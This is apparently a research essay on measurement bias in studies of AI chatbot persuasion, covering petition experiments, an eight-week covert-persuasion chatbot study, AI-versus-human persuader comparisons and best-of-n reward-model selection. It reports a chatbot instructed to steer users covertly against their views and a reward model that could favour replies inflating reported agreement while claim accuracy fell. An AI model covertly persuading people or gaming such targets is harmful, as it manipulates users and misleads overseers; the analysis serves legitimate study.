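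Noise in the estimates also pulls a correlation towards zero. In the first experiment, each of the 15 versions had only about 430 participants, so the share who signed could easily be off by 2 percentage points in either direction. The real differences between versions may have been smaller than that. Versions that focused on facts about the petition raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the others. When versions hardly differ in their effects on signing, a correlation with their effects on attitudes is hard to detect.

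The second experiment had about 1,000 people per strategy, and the effects on signing ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The researchers' test of whether the strategies differed gave a statistic of 22.4, when equally effective strategies would give about 7. The share of the variation between strategies that reflects real differences is therefore roughly

$$\frac{22.4-7}{22.4}\approx0.69$$

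Noise in the signing estimates would shrink a true correlation by a factor of $\sqrt{0.69}$, or 0.83, and noise in the attitude estimates would shrink it a little more. A true correlation of 0.8 would then typically appear as about 0.6. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.18, but with only eight strategies, chance could explain the rest of the gap.

#### Different people, different processes

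Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that attitudes and behaviour change through different processes, and they have evidence besides the two correlations. In the first experiment, instructions to use facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but did not produce a matching gain in signatures. In the second, the same approach was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at collecting signatures. Strategies that built up small commitments, or helped people plan when and how they would act, collected more signatures.

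The two effects also occurred mainly among different people. Attitudes changed most among those who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased most among those who had. This makes sense if signing requires a fairly high level of support. Someone who moves from strong opposition to neutrality has changed their mind considerably but still won't sign, and a long-standing supporter may need only a reminder. The researchers found that the ceiling on the attitude scale couldn't explain the pattern.

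Behaviour is therefore a limited check on survey answers. If more existing supporters sign a petition, that doesn't show that former opponents meant their new answers, and former opponents may have been sincere even if they don't sign. A fairer test would use an action that people near the middle might take, such as withdrawing a signature from an opposing petition or choosing between two organisations on opposite sides.

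#### Demand can affect a signature too

Participants could also have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The AI encouraged them for about seven minutes to sign a particular petition, and the form then appeared in the same study. Giving a real name and email address is only a small burden for someone who already agrees with the petition.

The control group had not discussed the petition or been encouraged to sign it. The measured effect therefore includes the effect of being asked, which can raise signatures even without a good argument. That might explain why all eight strategies worked and why their effects on signing varied much less than their effects on attitudes, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The researchers could separate the effect of asking from the effect of persuasion by adding a control group whose AI described the petition neutrally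 and mentioned that people could sign it.

The data fit poorly with one version of this explanation, in which some participants signed to be consistent with the support they had just reported. If that were the case, the strategies that raised reported support most should also have produced more signatures, but there was little evidence that they did.

Researchers could combine the checks by waiting weeks and then inviting participants to sign, in a message with no visible link to the experiment. That would be a harder test than either a disguised survey or an immediate signature, but the effects would probably be small and require a very large sample to detect.

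Behaviour is hard to use as a check when few people act. In one of Walter's experiments, participants could open a news article about Ukraine or copy a ready-made message to their representative in Congress, but so few did either that the study could hardly have detected a difference. In a second experiment, about immigration, participants decided how much of a dollar to give to someone with the opposite opinion. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average, and the study could reliably detect only differences of more than 7 cents between an AI conversation, a human conversation and a written text. The lack of significant effects on behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the changes in reported opinion were false.

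### Measuring attitudes away from the conversation

Researchers can also avoid an obvious persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot.

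Eight weeks later, everyone answered three questions about basic income at the start of a final survey. Some of those who had used the ordinary chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while the other participants chatted about autumn. Everyone then answered the three questions again. The covert effect, measured from the first round of answers, was 0.034 standard deviations, and the effect of the open conversation, measured from the second, was 0.36.

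Part of this tenfold gap could come from measurement. People in the open conversation answered immediately afterwards and had seen the same questions a few minutes earlier. On a question about whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them, they scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than people who had talked about autumn. Covert persuasion raised the same kind of rating by only 0.13. But the covert treatment was also weaker, and the researchers' other estimates indicate roughly how much of the gap that explains.

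#### Exposure and timing

Many people in the covert group never encountered an argument about basic income. The chatbot mentioned the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned at all. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the covert instructions affected only those people, the average effect on them is

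$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx0.067$$

Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from the unrounded figures (confidence interval 0 to 0.136). Missed exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two.

Timing may account for another factor of two. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect on those actually exposed was 0.14.

| Whose attitudes | Effect (standard deviations) | Share of the open conversation's effect |
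|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to covert persuasion | 0.034 | 9% |
| People actually exposed to it | 0.068 | 19% |
| Exposed, with an opening in the last seven days | 0.087 | 24% |
| Exposed, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 39% |
| People assigned to one open conversation | 0.36 | 100% |

The rise from 0.068 to 0.14 is consistent with the effect fading over time, but it could also be chance. The estimate for the last 24 hours has a standard error of 0.05, so the true effect could be from about 0.04 to 0.24. Velez and colleagues also chose these time windows after seeing the data and warn against reading the results as causal. People who discuss money or jobs with a chatbot on the day before a survey may differ from people who don't.

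#### Argument strength

If the 24-hour estimate is right, the open conversation was still about 2.6 times as effective as a covert one. It also contained much more argument. The sentences that named basic income had a median total of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one, almost four times as many. If persuasion rose in proportion to word count, the open conversation would have an effect of about 0.55 standard deviations, which is more than it had. Even with diminishing returns, the longer and more direct argument could explain the whole remaining gap.

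One result seems to count against this, but the study couldn't have detected the expected difference. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have an opportunity to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but the effect was no larger. If each conversation had the same effect, the top third would be only about 0.03 standard deviations ahead of the bottom third, and the standard error of that comparison would be roughly 0.04.

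A side experiment supports exposure as the main explanation. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which either presented it favourably or gave a balanced view. The instructions resembled those for covert persuasion, but everyone had a reason to discuss the subject. The favourable version had an effect of 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101, or 60% of its first value, but the margin of error was wide enough to include both almost complete fading and no fading.

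#### What measurement could still explain

Differences in exposure, timing and argument strength can therefore explain the tenfold gap without any measurement bias, but bias may still have contributed. For example, the open conversation's true effect could have been 0.25 standard deviations, with demand effects and the invitation to revise an answer adding the other 0.11. Argument strength would then explain less of the gap, and this account would fit the data equally well.

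Velez and colleagues' pilot study is another reason to be cautious about any single figure. In the pilot, 1,000 people on Prolific had one conversation, either about basic income or about an unrelated topic. The open conversation had an effect of 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 in the main experiment. Participants in the main experiment had answered a question about basic income nearly every week for three months, so they may have settled on an opinion or become reluctant to depart from it. But they were also different people, recruited differently, so the comparison can't show how much the repeated questions mattered.

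Measuring the open conversation's effect after a delay would make the comparison with covert persuasion fairer. If the effect faded as much as GPT-4o's did in the Hackenburg study, it would fall from 0.36 to between 0.13 and 0.15 standard deviations after a month. That is about twice the effect on people exposed to covert persuasion, from almost four times as many words of argument. Velez and colleagues had planned to survey everyone again after four weeks, which would have directly estimated the fading, but they cancelled the survey because the covert effect had been so small.

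## How the biases add up in one estimate and in a comparison

People who have answered beforehand may be slow to move from their first answer, and people who want to please the researchers may move too far. If both happen in the same study, the measured effect is roughly

$$M=(1-a)\tau+D$$

where $\tau$ is the true average effect, $a$ is the share of it that disappears because people answered beforehand, and $D$ is the demand effect in the persuasion group minus the demand effect in the control group. Rearranging gives the true effect behind a published one:

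$$\tau=\frac{M-D}{1-a}$$

### One estimate

This table applies the formula to a measured effect of 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Each cell gives the true effect in points.

| Attenuation ($a$) | $D=-1$ | $D=0$ | $D=+1$ | $D=+3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.2 | 13.8 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 10.0 |

The true effect could be from 7 to about 16 points. A large study might report a margin of error of half a point, but that margin covers only chance differences between the groups. The published figure can also be right by luck if the biases cancel, as they do when $a$ is 0.3 and $D$ is 3.

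Only the values of $a$ are based on direct evidence, and none of it comes from AI conversations. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* (2020), the preprint of Clifford and colleagues' six experiments, reports little to no bias, while Jordan and colleagues put $a$ at 0.2. The values of $D$ are assumptions, loosely based on the weak hints that de Quidt and colleagues gave their participants. On a scale with a standard deviation of 30, those hints would shift answers by about 2 points in either direction. If a persuasive chatbot instead worked like an explicit request for a favour, $D$ could be 9, and a measured effect of 10 points would correspond to a true effect of little more than 1 point.

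The two terms are also hard to separate. Jordan and colleagues compared whole designs, so their 20% already includes any extra demand that comes from seeing a question twice. They say their evidence can't separate the effects of priming, consistency and demand, which may work in opposite directions. $D$ should therefore include only the demand that would exist if people answered once, because otherwise the calculation counts some demand twice.

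We can be much more confident in the direction of the effect than in its size, as Liu and Zhang also found for carryover. The true effect would be zero only if $D$ equaled the full 10 points, whatever the value of $a$.

### Two conditions in one experiment

Researchers who compare two AI models or two prompts ask a narrower question, and some of the bias drops out. If $a$ is the same for both conditions, the measured gap between A and B is

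$$M_A-M_B=(1-a)(\tau_A-\tau_B)+(D_A-D_B)$$

Suppose model A truly moves people by 12 points and model B by 10:

| What biases the answers | A | B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% attenuation for both | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus 2 points of demand for both | 11.6 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| 20% attenuation, with 1 point of demand for A and 3 for B | 10.6 | 11.0 | −0.4 |
| 30% attenuation for A and 10% for B, no demand | 8.4 | 9.0 | −0.6 |

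Demand effects that are equal for both models cancel out in the comparison, and equal attenuation shrinks the gap but leaves A ahead. The ranking can reverse only if a bias affects one model more than the other. Here, demand effects would have to favor B by more than 1.6 points, for example because B argues more bluntly.

This kind of comparison also doesn't depend on the control group. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts, they excluded the control group and took the difference between the persuaded groups' final answers, so whether the control group had talked about dogs or phones didn't affect the result.

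Percentage gains are less robust than gaps in points. Telling a model to concentrate on facts raised its effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points, or by 27%. If both figures include 2 points from demand effects, the remaining effect rose from 6.34 to 8.60 points, or by 36%. Shared demand therefore makes the percentage gain too small, while attenuation alone would leave it unchanged.

Small differences between conditions are the easiest to distort. Giving the AI information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. In the first experiment, that information included the participant's initial score and their written reasons for it. If the AI mentioned these and people stuck to their first position slightly more as a result, an extra 4 percentage points of attenuation on a 12-point effect would hide about half a point of persuasion, and personalisation could be about twice as effective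 as it looked. Personalisation could also have no real effect, if people were more eager to oblige a chatbot that knew their views.

### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders using a design that removes many of these differences. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Three measured attitudes toward one of ten UK policies before and after the conversation, as in the earlier Hackenburg study. Software randomly matched participants with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic.

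The human persuaders had good reason to perform well. The selected laypeople were the best performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The elite debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their earlier conversations. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The best persuaders in most of these groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

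| Human persuaders | Their effect over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The experiments were single-blind, meaning that participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a program. Both groups also saw the same questions, gave a first answer in the same way and used the same chat window. Their beliefs about the study as a whole should have been the same on average, so the two groups should share much of $a$ and $D$.

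Participants could often have guessed whether their partner was an AI or a human. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought their partner was, because most took part in several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Someone who recognised a chatbot might have concluded that the study was about AI persuasion and either gone along with it or resisted. Someone who recognised a human might have been reluctant to tell a polite stranger that a 15-minute conversation hadn't changed their mind, which would inflate the human effect and make the AI's lead too small.

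Demand alone could explain the AI's lead over elite debaters only if it raised answers by 4.6 points more with an AI partner than with a human one. That is more than the gap de Quidt and colleagues found between answers given after weak upward hints and after weak downward hints, which is about 4 points on this scale. Attenuation is an even less likely explanation. If the AI and the debaters were equally persuasive, the first question would have to remove 36% of the debaters' effect and none of the AI's.

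In the second experiment, the researchers also limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The constrained AI did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it delivers, since the limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

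That is probably the main reason, but the limits also made the AI harder to recognise. Participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 0–100 scale, so any demand specific to chatbots should have fallen at the same time. Telling a random half of participants what kind of partner they had would show how much recognition matters.

The follow-up gives another reason to think that the AI's lead is largely real. When 2,782 participants answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI ahead by 1.5 (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by demand, meaning that people said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That is a fair argument against demand explaining the whole effect, but demand could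 still have produced much of the AI's initial effect, which shrank by 85%.

The comparison is more informative. If demand effects had made up a larger share of the AI's immediate effect than of the humans', the AI's effect should have faded more. Instead, about 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', although the human figure is imprecise and could be as high as 26%.

### Why separate studies can't be ranked

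The AI systems in the expert study moved people by about 12.9 points, and the best off-the-shelf model in the earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people by 11.8. This difference may not mean that AI became about a point more persuasive in a year, even though the same research group ran both studies on Prolific and asked three 0–100 questions before and after.

The figures don't support that conclusion. The expert study used ten policies that debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well, while the earlier model argued for stances from a set of nearly 700. Every AI in the expert study used the fact-heavy prompt, the most effective of the eight randomly assigned to the earlier models. Its conversations were also longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with a mean of 9 in the earlier study. Any of these differences could change the measured effect by a point.

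Even within the expert study, the AI's lead over the elite debaters depends on the comparison group. The lead is 4.6 points when the researchers pool the AI conversations from all three attitude experiments, and 6.0 points when they use only those from the debaters' own experiment. The second comparison is cleaner because random assignment makes people comparable only within an experiment.

Studies by different teams usually have less in common than these two. Suppose five teams test exactly the same conversation, which has a true effect of 12 points compared with an unrelated chat. Let the standard deviation be 30, $a$ be 0.2 and $D$ be 2 points, and let a neutral chat about the policy raise support by 4 points on its own:

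| How the team measures the effect | Calculation | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, unrelated chat as control | 0.8 × 12 + 2 | 11.6 points |
| Only after, unrelated chat as control | 12 + 2 | 14.0 points |
| Before and after, neutral chat about the policy as control | 0.8 × (12 − 4) + 2 | 8.4 points |
| Only in a disguised survey a month later, when 40% survives | 0.4 × 12 | 4.8 points |
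| As in the top row, but on a five-point scale | 11.6 ÷ 25 | 0.46 steps |

A reader who ranked these results would conclude that one chatbot was nearly three times as persuasive as another. Converting the units is easy if the teams publish their raw figures, but correcting for the other differences requires assumptions about $a$, $D$ and the control conversation. With the ranges used earlier, the true effect behind a measured effect of 10 points could be as high as 15.7. A second study would have to report almost 19 points for its lowest plausible value ($19-3=16$) to be clearly higher than that.

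The fourth experiment in the expert study measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to the charity Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report both this 14.7-pence lead and the 5.9-point lead on attitudes in "percentage points", but the two numbers can't show whether AI has a larger advantage in fundraising than in argument, because pence donated and points on an attitude scale measure different things. About four and a half months later, when participants received a new bonus to divide, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

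### When the reported change becomes the training target

Measurement bias can also affect how an AI system behaves if developers train it on the measurements. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores another model's possible outputs, on 56,283 persuasive conversations. It predicted how much each participant's reported attitude would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change.

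With two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, this raised the measured effect by 2.32 points. For commercial models, the average gain was 0.63 points. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. This may be partly because participants' answers happened to be noisy in many of the conversations with large reported changes.

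The reward model's target is the reported change, so it contains the same biases as any other estimate. For a possible reply $r$, the predicted change is roughly

$$R(r)=(1-a_r)\,\tau_r+D_r$$

and the system picks the reply with the highest total, wherever the points come from. Suppose one reply would truly move a participant by 10 points and add 1 point of demand, while another would move them by 7 and add 4. With 20% attenuation for both, the reported changes would be 9 and 9.6. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would choose the reply that persuades less.

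Some biases don't affect the choice between replies. Regression to the mean, for example, raises or lowers every score equally, because all the possible replies are for the same person at the same moment. Anything that varies between replies can distort the choice, such as a remark that it takes courage to change one's mind, or a question that gets the participant to declare agreement just before the survey. The reward model may also learn correlations that aren't causal. If chatbots tend to write "as we've agreed" to people who are already changing their minds, that phrase will predict a large change without having caused it.

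Testing the trained system with the same three questions straight after the conversation can't expose the problem, because the test counts any increase in demand effects as persuasion. The published results don't rule the problem out. The reward model added about 1.15 checkable claims per conversation to the Llama models' arguments. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Better arguments may account for the rest, and there is no direct evidence that the reward model favoured replies that merely produced agreeable answers. The target didn't reward accuracy either, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points.

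A fairer test would measure an outcome that wasn't used in training, such as answers to a disguised survey weeks later. Researchers could also train on delayed answers, but they would have fewer of them, and the effects to predict would be much smaller.

### A design that would estimate the biases

One experiment could measure most of the quantities assumed in the model. The sample sizes below are for a true effect of 12 points, a standard deviation of 30, a correlation of 0.9 between answers before and after the conversation, and 80% power.

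| Addition to the experiment | What researchers could detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A random 70% of people answer only afterwards | Attenuation of 20% | 10,100 people |
| Some people read that the researchers expect higher answers, others that they expect lower ones | A 3-point gap between the two, in the persuaded group and in the control group | 1,200 more people |
| A disguised survey a month later | A remaining effect of 4.8 points | 1,750 invitations, if 70% reply |
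| Results in raw units | – | No extra people |

The study needs about 11,300 people in total, because the disguised survey goes to people who are already in it. An ordinary pre-post experiment would need only about 40 people to show that a 12-point effect exists, so checking the measurement takes far more people than finding the effect. But for their three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues collected nearly seven times as many responses as the 11,300 needed here.

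Even with 10,100 people, an estimate of 20% for $a$ would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Researchers wouldn't need $a$ to correct the overall effect, though, because the 7,070 people who answered only once would give an estimate of that effect without attenuation, with a margin of error of 1.4 points.

De Quidt and colleagues suggest another use for the statements about expected answers, besides putting bounds on $D$. If everyone in both groups reads that the researchers expect higher answers, the groups should have similar beliefs about what the researchers want, and more of the demand should cancel. In their key-pressing task, every estimate of the effect of pay obtained this way was within 10% of the ordinary estimate. However, the method requires additional assumptions. Demand cancels only if the statement shifts answers about equally in both groups, and researchers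 would have to check this in an AI experiment.

To compare two prompts, researchers need to use the statements in both conditions. Detecting a 3-point difference between the conditions in how strongly people respond to the statements would take about 2,400 people. Researchers would still have to assume that if people respond more to an explicit statement under one prompt, that prompt also produced a larger demand effect without the statement.

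Disguising the later survey for all participants is a better use of the sample than disguising it for half and comparing the two halves. With about 7,070 replies, that comparison could detect only differences of about 4 points or more, and 4 points is nearly as large as the whole remaining effect.

Reporting in raw units means publishing the mean, the standard deviation and the number of people who gave each answer, for every group and every round of questions, along with the question wording and the control conversation. Other researchers can then calculate the change in scale points, standard deviations or shares of people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have published enough data to reproduce their results, but they hold back most of the transcripts, partly because conversations labelled with the attitude change that followed could be used to train persuasive models.
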